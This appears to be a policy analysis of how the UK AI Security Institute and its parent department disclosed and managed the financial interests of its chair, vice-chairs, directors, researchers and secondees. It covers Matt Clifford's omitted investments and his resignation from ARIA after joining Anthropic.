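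Geoffrey Irving left in 2026 and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that researches how to keep highly advanced AI under control. He did not return to his former employers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so there is less concern that his new role could be a reward for lenient testing. A non-profit can still seek government grants or money from developers, and the founder's old colleagues at AISI may have to judge its work. Under the business appointment rules, the department could address this by barring a leaver from involvement in bids for government funding for a fixed period.

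## What was published, and when

Ian Hogarth had chaired AISI for sixteen months before the government named any of the companies whose shares he had agreed to sell. It had published Matt Clifford's interests eight days earlier, after someone requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. There is no public register of shares held by AISI's directors and researchers.

| Date | What became public |
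|---|---|
| 18 June 2023 | Hogarth's promise to sell some holdings, with no company named |
| 10 October 2024 | Clifford's first register of interests |
| 14 October 2024 | A web page for DSIT's registers |
| 18 October 2024 | Hogarth's first register |
| Early 2025 | Clifford's register, updated for his job as the prime minister's adviser |
| 24 February 2025 | New versions of both registers |
| March 2025 | A list of 449 companies in which Clifford's firm had stakes |

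### Sixteen months without a company's name

The government put Hogarth's promise in the notes to editors at the end of *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The notes gave the type of company involved but did not name the companies. A well-informed reader might have guessed that Anthropic was one of them, but probably not Conjecture or Lakera. Readers also had no way to check whether Hogarth had sold anything.

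The request that led DSIT to publish Clifford's register arrived on 12 September 2024. It covered him and Saul Klein, who also held shares in Faculty and a position at DSIT. Klein's declaration was already in the department's annual report. DSIT published Clifford's on the day it replied, "recognising the wider public interest" in it. The department set up its page of registers four days later and added Hogarth's four days after that. It gave no reason for publishing Hogarth's register then, but the timing suggests the request about Clifford prompted this.

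Clifford's register lists all 40 companies in which he had invested directly, including those with little obvious connection to AI, such as the childcare business Koru Kids. Hogarth's omits the investments that DSIT considered unrelated to AISI's work.

Other public bodies also leave out interests they consider irrelevant. The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council (2026), which advises ministers, publishes only the financial interests it considers directly relevant to its work, though members declare the rest privately. ARIA, the research funding agency that Clifford chaired, publishes no personal shareholdings. Leaving interests out protects people's privacy, but outsiders have to trust the department's view of what is relevant. Readers can point to one of Clifford's companies if they think it could conflict with his public work, but they cannot tell from Hogarth's register which companies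 to ask about.

### Registers that fell out of date

DSIT gave Hogarth's reappointment as the only reason for updating his register in February 2025. When it updated Clifford's on the same day, it recorded that he had sold his Faculty shares. Hogarth's sales were therefore probably already in the October 2024 version, which would mean he had sold his Anthropic shares by then.

DSIT had not updated either register again by January 2026, and both were out of date. Hogarth's gave 9 December 2025 as the end of his term, but the New York Times described him as chair in May 2026, so ministers had presumably extended his appointment. The 2023 agreement probably still applied, since it was tied to his work as chair, but it could have been changed for the new term, and the public cannot tell whether it was.

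Clifford's register gave 12 January 2026 as the end of his job as the prime minister's adviser, but according to Markson, Clifford had left at the end of July 2025. Some of his restrictions lasted for ten weeks after he left, so they would have ended around 9 October 2025 if Markson is right. Anyone relying on the register would have expected them to last until 23 March 2026.

The same register describes Clifford's membership of AISI's advisory board as "ongoing". No public document appears to give the date he left. He later joined Anthropic, a company AISI tests, and the date would show how soon he did so after helping to oversee AISI.

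It is also hard to find out whether DSIT has published any new registers. In June 2026, the latest entry in the update log on DSIT's page of registers was from October 2024, when Hogarth's register was added. But the log is incomplete. DSIT published *Lord Willetts' declared outside interests* (2025), which covers the chair of its Regulatory Innovation Office, without adding an entry. Anyone looking for a new register therefore has to search for each person separately.

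Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported AISI's move to a new office for the prime minister and the cabinet. The move may cause further delays. Hogarth made his agreement with DSIT's Permanent Secretary, so another official presumably now has to enforce it and keep the register up to date.

### No register for Jade Leung

The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that Leung would become AISI's vice-chair. The announcement covered her new government roles and her Stanford fellowship but not her financial interests, and no register of those interests appears to be public. Leung used to work at OpenAI, which raises the question of whether she still owns any of its equity.

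Whether she has to publish her interests may depend on her employment status, which the announcement does not state. If ministers appointed her directly, as they did Hogarth and Clifford, she should come under the same code of conduct, which requires appointees to declare relevant interests publicly. If she is still a civil servant, she would normally declare them only to the department.

The same problem arose a year earlier, when Leung replaced Clifford as the prime minister's adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* described a job that included preparing for AI's impacts and using AI to support economic growth. DSIT had published 15 conditions for Clifford, an investor, when he took the job, but no similar document appears to be public for Leung, a former OpenAI employee. She may have been treated differently because she already worked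 at AISI.

### Why the registers contain no values

DSIT used two exemptions in its October 2024 reply. One was section 21 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that the requester can reasonably get elsewhere. DSIT formally withheld Clifford's declaration under this exemption, having put it online the same day.

Section 40(2) protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. DSIT used it to withhold four kinds of information:

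- the value of a person's shareholdings
- the names and contact details of officials below the senior civil service
- a home address
- banking arrangements

DSIT said that releasing this information would be unlawful and unfair under data protection law. Unlike some exemptions, this one did not require DSIT to decide whether the public interest favoured disclosure. DSIT still had to consider whether anyone's legitimate interest in the information outweighed the person's privacy, and it attached its assessment to the reply.

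The value of a shareholding matters in judging a conflict of interest, while a home address is almost irrelevant. Without values, a £500 stake in Faculty looks the same in a register as a £5 million one. DSIT could have published a range instead of an exact amount. Members of Parliament have to register any shareholding worth more than £70,000, so voters can see that it is large without learning its exact value. DSIT itself considered value when it set the £2,500 limit in Clifford's terms on fund investments.

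The case for withholding the values of Clifford's shares weakened in January 2025. When he accepted his terms as the prime minister's adviser, which DSIT reproduced in his register, he agreed that the department could release information about potential conflicts under the Freedom of Information Act. The register that DSIT published the following month still contained no values.

Researchers have more protection because most are probably below the senior civil service. If DSIT's successor takes the same approach, it will not release their names, let alone their shareholdings. A request for total numbers would be more likely to succeed, because a reply that, for example, 12 of AISI's 200 staff had declared shares in AI developers would not identify anyone.

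The department could still refuse such a request because of the cost. Central government can turn down requests that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, which is £600 at £25 an hour. If an official needed ten minutes to check each declaration, checking 200 would take about 33 hours, and the department could refuse. A request about 100 technical staff would take about 17 hours, within the limit. A searchable database would make either request much quicker to answer.

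The person who made the 2024 request also asked how many potential conflicts officials had found when Clifford led the review of AI policy. DSIT replied that it held no total, and referred instead to the measures the Permanent Secretary had agreed.

### The companies missing from Clifford's register

Clifford's register listed his shares in his investment firm, Entrepreneur First, but not the hundreds of companies the firm had stakes in. It also left out his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invested in AI businesses. The fund was an offshoot of Hakluyt, which advises companies on business and politics.

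In January 2025, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale asked DSIT why the Hakluyt role was missing. The department replied that Clifford had left the fund, but the fund's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down that week, after the newsletter had started asking questions.

Clifford joined the advisory board in June 2024, a month before he began the government's review of AI policy, and was still on it when DSIT published his interests. His departure therefore does not explain why the role was missing from the October 2024 register. He told Democracy for Sale that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings and that he had not advised the fund on any AI company. If so, the conflict was probably small, but readers of the register could not judge that for themselves.

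The omissions seem to have been the department's decision. Democracy for Sale understood that Clifford had told DSIT about the Hakluyt role and the investments held through Entrepreneur First. DSIT said he had declared all his relevant interests "in full", but did not answer the newsletter's questions about why it had left some out.

The newsletter also said it understood that DSIT had withheld the list of Entrepreneur First's investments because it was commercially sensitive. It did not quote an official giving that reason, and the department did not explain how it had weighed commercial sensitivity against transparency. In its October 2024 reply, DSIT had told the requester only that it had left "sensitive personal information" out of the published declaration, a phrase that hardly describes a list of companies. If Clifford had declared the investments by then, the requester could not have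 known from the reply that hundreds of companies were missing.

Commercial sensitivity could be a good reason to withhold a few of the names. A start-up may not have announced its investors yet, and a rival could learn from the list which products the firm was backing. It is a weaker reason to withhold all of them, because British companies give details of their shareholders to Companies House, the public register. Democracy for Sale used those records to find Entrepreneur First's stake in Accurx. Commercial sensitivity also cannot explain the missing Hakluyt role, which the fund had advertised on its own website.

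DSIT released the list about two months later, in response to another information request. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported in March 2025 that the list contained 449 technology companies, many of them in health and life sciences. That was about ten times the 44 companies named in the register, 40 of which Clifford had invested in directly and four of which were held through a related partnership, EF3 Holdings.

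These indirect stakes could be valuable. Suppose that Entrepreneur First owned 8% of a start-up worth £10 million and Clifford owned a quarter of Entrepreneur First. His indirect stake in the start-up would be 2%, or £200,000, the same value as the researcher's stake in a developer in the earlier example. The register does not give Clifford's actual share of Entrepreneur First, so even someone with the full list of companies cannot work out what he stood to gain.

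Once the names were public, journalists could look for connections that the register had not shown. Democracy for Sale found that at least eight of the companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied for AI developers to be exempt from copyright law. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the group's board. These links matter more for Clifford's advice on AI policy than for AISI's tests, but they show that a list of names can be useful even without the value of each holding.

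DSIT does not appear to have added the 449 companies to the official register. In January 2026, the latest version was still the one from 24 February 2025, so a reader who relied on it would have missed most of Clifford's investments.

### What senior civil servants have to publish

The Cabinet Office's *Letter from the Cabinet Secretary* (2021) told departments to publish the relevant interests of everyone on their boards, including senior civil servants. *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* keeps that requirement and also tells departments to publish the paid outside jobs of all senior civil servants, whether or not they are on a board. Trendall (2023) reported in *Cabinet Office to create register of senior civil servants' second jobs* that the Cabinet Office would collect the departments' lists in one place online.

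For each outside job, a department publishes the official's name and government post, the outside employer and the job title. It can leave out an entry if publishing it might put the official or their family at risk. It does not have to publish voluntary work. For officials who are not on the board, it also does not have to publish shares, family ties or the steps a manager took to deal with a conflict.

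This requirement is narrow. If a start-up pays a senior official in share options for advising it at weekends, the department should publish the job. But the department does not have to publish anything if she has the same options from a job she left before joining the government, because they are not a second job.

Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, was not on the list for the year to March 2024. DSIT (2024) named only Alison Campbell, the head of a government office that helps public bodies make use of their inventions. Ilott presumably had no paid outside job to report. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* describes a career in government and at a think tank, so he is unlikely to have held employee shares in an AI developer. His interests still mattered after he stopped running AISI, because in August 2025 he took a senior DSIT post that made him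 responsible for it.

Adam Beaumont, who replaced him until August 2026, also came from the public sector. The UK government's *Interim Director* describes his work at GCHQ, including running an AI research laboratory and building partnerships with companies. Neither biography is a declaration of interests, and either man could have private investments.

Henry de Zoete, the present director, is the most likely of the three to have relevant investments, because he has backed more than 100 young companies. DSIT's list of outside jobs does not cover these investments. The public knows that Hogarth owned shares in Lakera, a small security company, but not whether de Zoete, who runs AISI from day to day, owns shares in a similar business. He could make this clear by publishing a list of his investments himself.

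### Secondees

The central guidance on outside interests does not require departments to publish a list of people on secondment or the organisations that sent them. Clifford's register does mention one past secondee to DSIT, a member of his family who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit. It does not name the person or the team they joined. DSIT included the secondment only because of the family tie.

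Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior staff to DSIT, and that Faculty had placed an employee there. The Tony Blair Institute had also hired a senior official who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. The article did not link any of these people to AISI.

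AISI could publish useful information about its secondees without naming them. An entry such as "one researcher from a university, 12 months" would protect the researcher's privacy and show that they did not come from an AI developer. The table shows what is public about the interests of each group at AISI.

| Group | Names of holdings | Values | Remedies | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (Hogarth) | Five companies he sold or made arrangements for, plus his directorships; other investments unnamed | None | Main terms of his agreement | Start of his appointment, but not the dates of sales |
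| Former vice-chair (Clifford) | 44 companies and six funds in the register; 449 more companies through an information request | None | Terms for his other government roles, but none for AISI | Start of his AISI role, but not its end; Faculty shares sold by 24 February 2025 |
| Vice-chair (Leung) | None | None | None | Announcement of her appointment |
| Directors | None; only paid outside jobs | None | None | Approximate dates in post |
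| Researchers | None in a government register | None | General civil service rules only | None |
| Secondees | None | None | Template terms only | Length of the posts advertised in 2024 |

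## How observers judged the arrangements

Most public criticism of conflicts of interest around AISI has been about Matt Clifford, first over what DSIT published about his investments and then over his move to Anthropic in September 2026. Ian Hogarth has been criticised much less, and press coverage of his Anthropic shares focused on the money he lost by selling them. Nobody in Parliament or the press appears to have publicly judged how AISI handles its researchers' shares. Observers have mostly described the hiring of those researchers as a success.

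### Research staff

On 8 November 2023, within a week of AISI's launch, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Dawn Butler MP asking where AISI would find its experts. Mian replied that it was hiring from universities and the industry, and that the quality of the recruits had "pleasantly surprised" him. He said people in the industry recognised that it should not mark its own homework and wanted to help the government do the marking.

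This is a fair defence of the recruits' motives, because someone who takes a large pay cut to test models for the government probably cares about getting the answer right. But that person could still own £200,000 of shares in a developer. Butler's next question was about AISI's funding.

At the same hearing, Clifford described a stricter approach to another government project, an international report on the science of AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The government had asked other countries to nominate experts without "big commercial interests". The government has never announced such a condition for AISI's researchers. The difference is defensible, because academics can summarise published research well, while AISI needs people who can break the newest models. Still, the government evidently thought that commercial interests could damage a scientific report's credibility,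 and the same concern applies to AISI's reports.

In May 2024 the committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep helping it recruit, Research Professional News reported. The committee's "major concern" was that AISI could not get access to some developers' future models. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused. The MPs worried more about the companies' power over AISI than about its staff's ties to them. That was a sensible priority, since staff cannot test a model, fairly or unfairly, without access to it. But naming the companies that refused access would not expose a negotiator who accepted a poor deal because she owned shares in the company.

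TIME came closest to judging whether the researchers were independent. In January 2025 it described AISI as a place where researchers could work on safety "away from the conflicts of interest they'd face in industry". This is true of AISI as an employer, because it earns nothing from launching a model, but a researcher who joined with shares in a developer or hopes to return to one may still have a conflict.

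The New York Times reported, in an article the Indian Express also carried, that AISI's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Gemini. A team protecting one company would probably not have that record, though the record does not rule out smaller favours. If testers found ten serious faults in each of two companies' models but reported only seven for one company, both models would still appear to have major gaps.

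Recent commentary has covered the institute as a whole. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called AISI highly effective and credited it with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. They worried that it has no legal power to demand models and depends on the developers' goodwill. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House magazine, Taylor (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

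### The chair

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the parliamentary recommendation most relevant to Hogarth. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, warned that the appearance of conflicts of interest could undermine confidence in the government's work on AI. The committee accepted that some conflicts were inevitable and commended business leaders who lost money by entering public service. For high-profile AI roles, it recommended that the government publish more about the steps agreed with each person to address conflicts, and confirm within six months of an appointment that the person had completed them.

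On that timetable, the government would have confirmed Hogarth's sales by December 2023, ten months before DSIT named the companies. Following the recommendation would have required little work from the department, and it would have spared Hogarth some suspicion, because he had apparently done what he promised long before the public could check.

### Clifford as an adviser

At the November 2023 hearing, Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for AISI after serving as the prime minister's representative at the Bletchley summit. "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders," he replied. He said he would support AISI in whatever way it asked, "consistent with my responsibilities to my shareholders". He joined its advisory board that month.

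Any company director could have given that answer. The obvious next question was what he would do if AISI's interests conflicted with those of his shareholders, but Butler instead asked whether the declaration governments had signed at the summit was binding.

Later in the hearing Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over those meant to oversee it. He pointed out that the government was asking a handful of very large companies, and no small ones, to open their models to safety tests. This is a good reply to the claim that the summit was designed to protect big developers from competition, but it does not address who carries out the tests and what they own.

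The sharpest criticism came in March 2025, after DSIT released the list of 449 companies in which Clifford's firm had stakes. Democracy for Sale reported that transparency campaigners considered the earlier disclosure "extremely inadequate". George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption, an anti-corruption charity, said that withholding hundreds of interests "raises serious questions about whether [the department] is robustly managing these potential conflicts".

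Havenhand's point is about confidence, since people outside DSIT could not check its decisions without knowing which companies were involved. DSIT may have managed every one of those interests properly in private, and publishing a full list does not guarantee that a department manages them well.

In the same article, Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge University, said the government should listen to a wider circle of experts. An unnamed industry source objected that the government had asked one man whose firm had so many AI investments to write AI policy, and had then accepted all his recommendations on the day he published them. More disclosure would not satisfy either critic. An adviser who had sold every share would still know mostly founders and investors, and would probably see policy as they do.

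In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a former member of the Conservative government praised AISI and called Clifford "an apolitical official", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The description was fair, since Clifford had worked for prime ministers of both main parties. It did not address his commercial independence, however, and three months after the debate he had a job at Anthropic.

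### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's new job led to the clearest public test of recusal for a senior figure in British AI policy. The dispute was about his role as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he had held since 2022. ARIA funds scientific research and does not test AI models. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of improper conduct.

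The science minister, McDonald (2026), told the Commons committee that officials had learned on 31 July 2026 that ARIA's chair intended to join Anthropic. Officials considered whether he could stay on, and in August the interim Permanent Secretary of ARIA's parent department agreed terms with him. He would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against the company gaining from what he learned at ARIA.

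His job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. According to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*, the job was full-time and put him in charge of the company's relations with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would be part of a policy and global affairs team of 70 people.

ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, under a commercial licence. Anthropic said that Clifford had no involvement in those dealings and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps confidential information from someone with a conflict of interest.

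Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it on AI. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

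Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web. Onwurah called his decision the right one but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

A second committee chair, Liam Byrne, put six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked how much the department had considered appearances, and whether it would publish its assessment and review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies. He requested answers by 11 September, but no reply appears to be public.

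Reynolds asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. McDonald described the terms for those two months in much more detail than the August terms. He only summarised the August terms, so they may have been broader than the table suggests.

| Subject | Terms agreed in August | Terms until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Stay out of those that could benefit Anthropic | Stay out of those that could shape the wider AI sector to Anthropic's disproportionate benefit, including funding decisions |
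| Information | Safeguards against use for Anthropic's advantage | The same, and ARIA must handle sensitive information on the AI sector with care |
| Partnerships | None described | No agreements between ARIA and Anthropic |
| Publicity | None described | No use of the chair's position to promote Anthropic or help it raise money |
| Monitoring | Department keeps the terms under review | ARIA reports to the department every fortnight |

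The ban on partnerships is the most interesting of these terms because it restricted ARIA as well as Clifford. If a chair leaves the room during a decision, his colleagues still know which company pays him. The ban avoided that problem by ruling out new partnerships with Anthropic, so his colleagues had none to decide on. ARIA could easily manage without them for two months, but over a four-year term it might miss useful research because of its chair's other job.

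Recusal would also have affected a growing part of Clifford's job. Suppose four of the ten items on an ARIA board agenda involved AI companies or research they might use. Clifford would have had to consider leaving the room for those four, and someone else would have had to chair the meeting in his absence. A biologist at AISI who avoids one company's test misses much less of their work.

The August arrangement lasted only five days once it drew public attention. It failed to reassure Parliament, but there is no evidence that Clifford broke its terms, and ARIA and Anthropic both said that the ethical wall had not been breached. The arrangement ended too soon to show whether recusal would have kept his new job from influencing ARIA's decisions.

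It was also an unusually hard case. Clifford was about to join Anthropic, whereas most of AISI's recruits from industry have presumably left their companies. His job would be to represent Anthropic to governments, including the British one. A former engineer who no longer owns shares has a much weaker tie, and treating the two alike would be unfair.

### What the government did not answer

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. His answers to her questions about safeguards and information were fairly complete. On the assessment, he gave the dates, the code of conduct officials had applied and the result, but not why they had thought recusal would be enough. He did not directly answer her question about when a conflict is too serious for recusal.

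That answer would have been useful beyond ARIA. AISI's managers have to make the same judgement about every senior recruit who owns shares in a developer, and the government could have given them a general test. One possible test is whether stepping back from decisions about that developer would exclude the recruit from most of the decisions they were hired to make. If it would, they should give up either the shares or the post.

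McDonald asked officials to look at how Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, one of DSIT's successor departments, could strengthen its management of conflicts of interest. AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office, so the review may not affect its staff, although McDonald said officials would keep working with the Cabinet Office on these matters.

Neither Onwurah nor McDonald mentioned Clifford's place on AISI's advisory board in their letters. The omission was surprising because Onwurah also asked in hers whether developers were testing their models well enough before release. AISI tests Anthropic's models, so a seat on AISI's board would have been a more direct conflict than chairing a research funder. The date he left is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two roles overlapped.

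### Do stricter rules follow?

Defenders of the present approach argue that testing needs people who have built advanced models. This is a convincing argument against ending AISI's hiring from the industry, because a tester who has never worked on a chatbot's safeguards will probably take longer to find a way around them. But it does not justify letting testers from the industry keep their shares, because they would still have their knowledge after selling them.

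The argument is also stronger for researchers than for advisers and board members, because AISI cannot easily replace an expert in breaking safeguards. But it should be able to find someone with business experience and no large investment in AI, even if they are less well connected than Clifford.

Hogarth's sale is the best evidence against the suspicion that people joined AISI to get rich. He reportedly gave up at least $10 million, and afterwards had no personal stake in Anthropic's results. But the sale was a condition of one person's appointment, and it does not show what the department asked of anyone else. It is also weak evidence of what researchers would accept, because Hogarth was already a successful investor, while a young engineer might have most of her savings in one company's shares.

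The most serious argument against a strict rule is that the cost of selling could drive recruits away. Nobody has published how many candidates turned AISI down because of their shares, so the size of this effect is unknown. Mian's pleasant surprise came five months after the government announced that Hogarth would sell his holdings, but it is weak evidence either way, because the announcement was about the chair and researchers had no reason to expect the same terms. AISI could easily find out by asking candidates who decline an offer for their reasons.

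For Anthropic's former staff, the argument is weaker than it was in 2023. A recruit who sold then missed a rise of more than 300-fold in the company's value, before dilution. Another rise of that size from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth about $500 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Someone who sells now, once any restrictions on selling have ended, keeps the past gains and can invest the money elsewhere. She may still miss a good return, but not a 300-fold one. The argument remains strong for employees of young private companies, whose shares may be hard to sell and could still multiply in value.

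It would be better to require a sale only from leaders and anyone who tests a developer's models, and only if their shares are worth more than a published minimum. Other staff could keep their shares if they stayed away from work that could affect those shares. Recruits could then work out before applying whether they would have to sell. Requiring every employee to sell would be simpler and would spare managers awkward decisions about colleagues, but it would also force a press officer to sell £500 of Alphabet shares for almost no benefit.

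Critics of the "revolving door" between government and industry worry about people who leave government for industry. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can make it harder for the government to argue for caution later. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, welcomed Clifford's resignation and called for a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens.

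The objection can be partly answered in Clifford's case. He had left his post as the prime minister's adviser more than a year before the announcement, and the published restrictions on his activities had probably ended about eleven months before it. Much of what he knew about unannounced policy would have been out of date by then, but his knowledge of how ministers and officials think would last much longer, and no reasonable waiting period would remove it.

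A very long ban on joining developers would be hard on AISI's researchers, who accept short contracts partly because they can return to the industry. A short waiting period and a ban on helping a new employer prepare for AISI's tests would deal with much of the practical risk, though they would not satisfy Kidron, who wants a clearer separation.

The government's replies on disclosure have been the least convincing. DSIT said that Clifford had declared everything relevant, but the complaint was that the public could not see what he had declared. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the total number of staff who own shares in developers, or how many of them sold their shares or changed their work, though it is a good reason not to publish a junior researcher's savings under her name. The main argument against a strict rule requiring staff to sell their shares is that it would deter recruits,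 but publishing these figures would be unlikely to deter any.

Parliament could also examine the staff's interests in private, but MPs would need a meeting with the institute, and they have had difficulty arranging one. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and received no confirmation until September. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and work, not conflicts of interest, and the delay may have been just a scheduling failure in a busy summer.

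Cavanaugh and Camilleri worried most about AISI's dependence on the developers' goodwill, which stricter rules for staff would not end. TIME pointed to a wider pressure on ministers, who have reason not to antagonise AI companies because they hope the companies will help the economy. In August 2026, a month before Clifford's job became public, Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal for computing power with the British company Nscale. If AISI had a legal right to test models, its managers could assign testers without worrying about how a developer might react.
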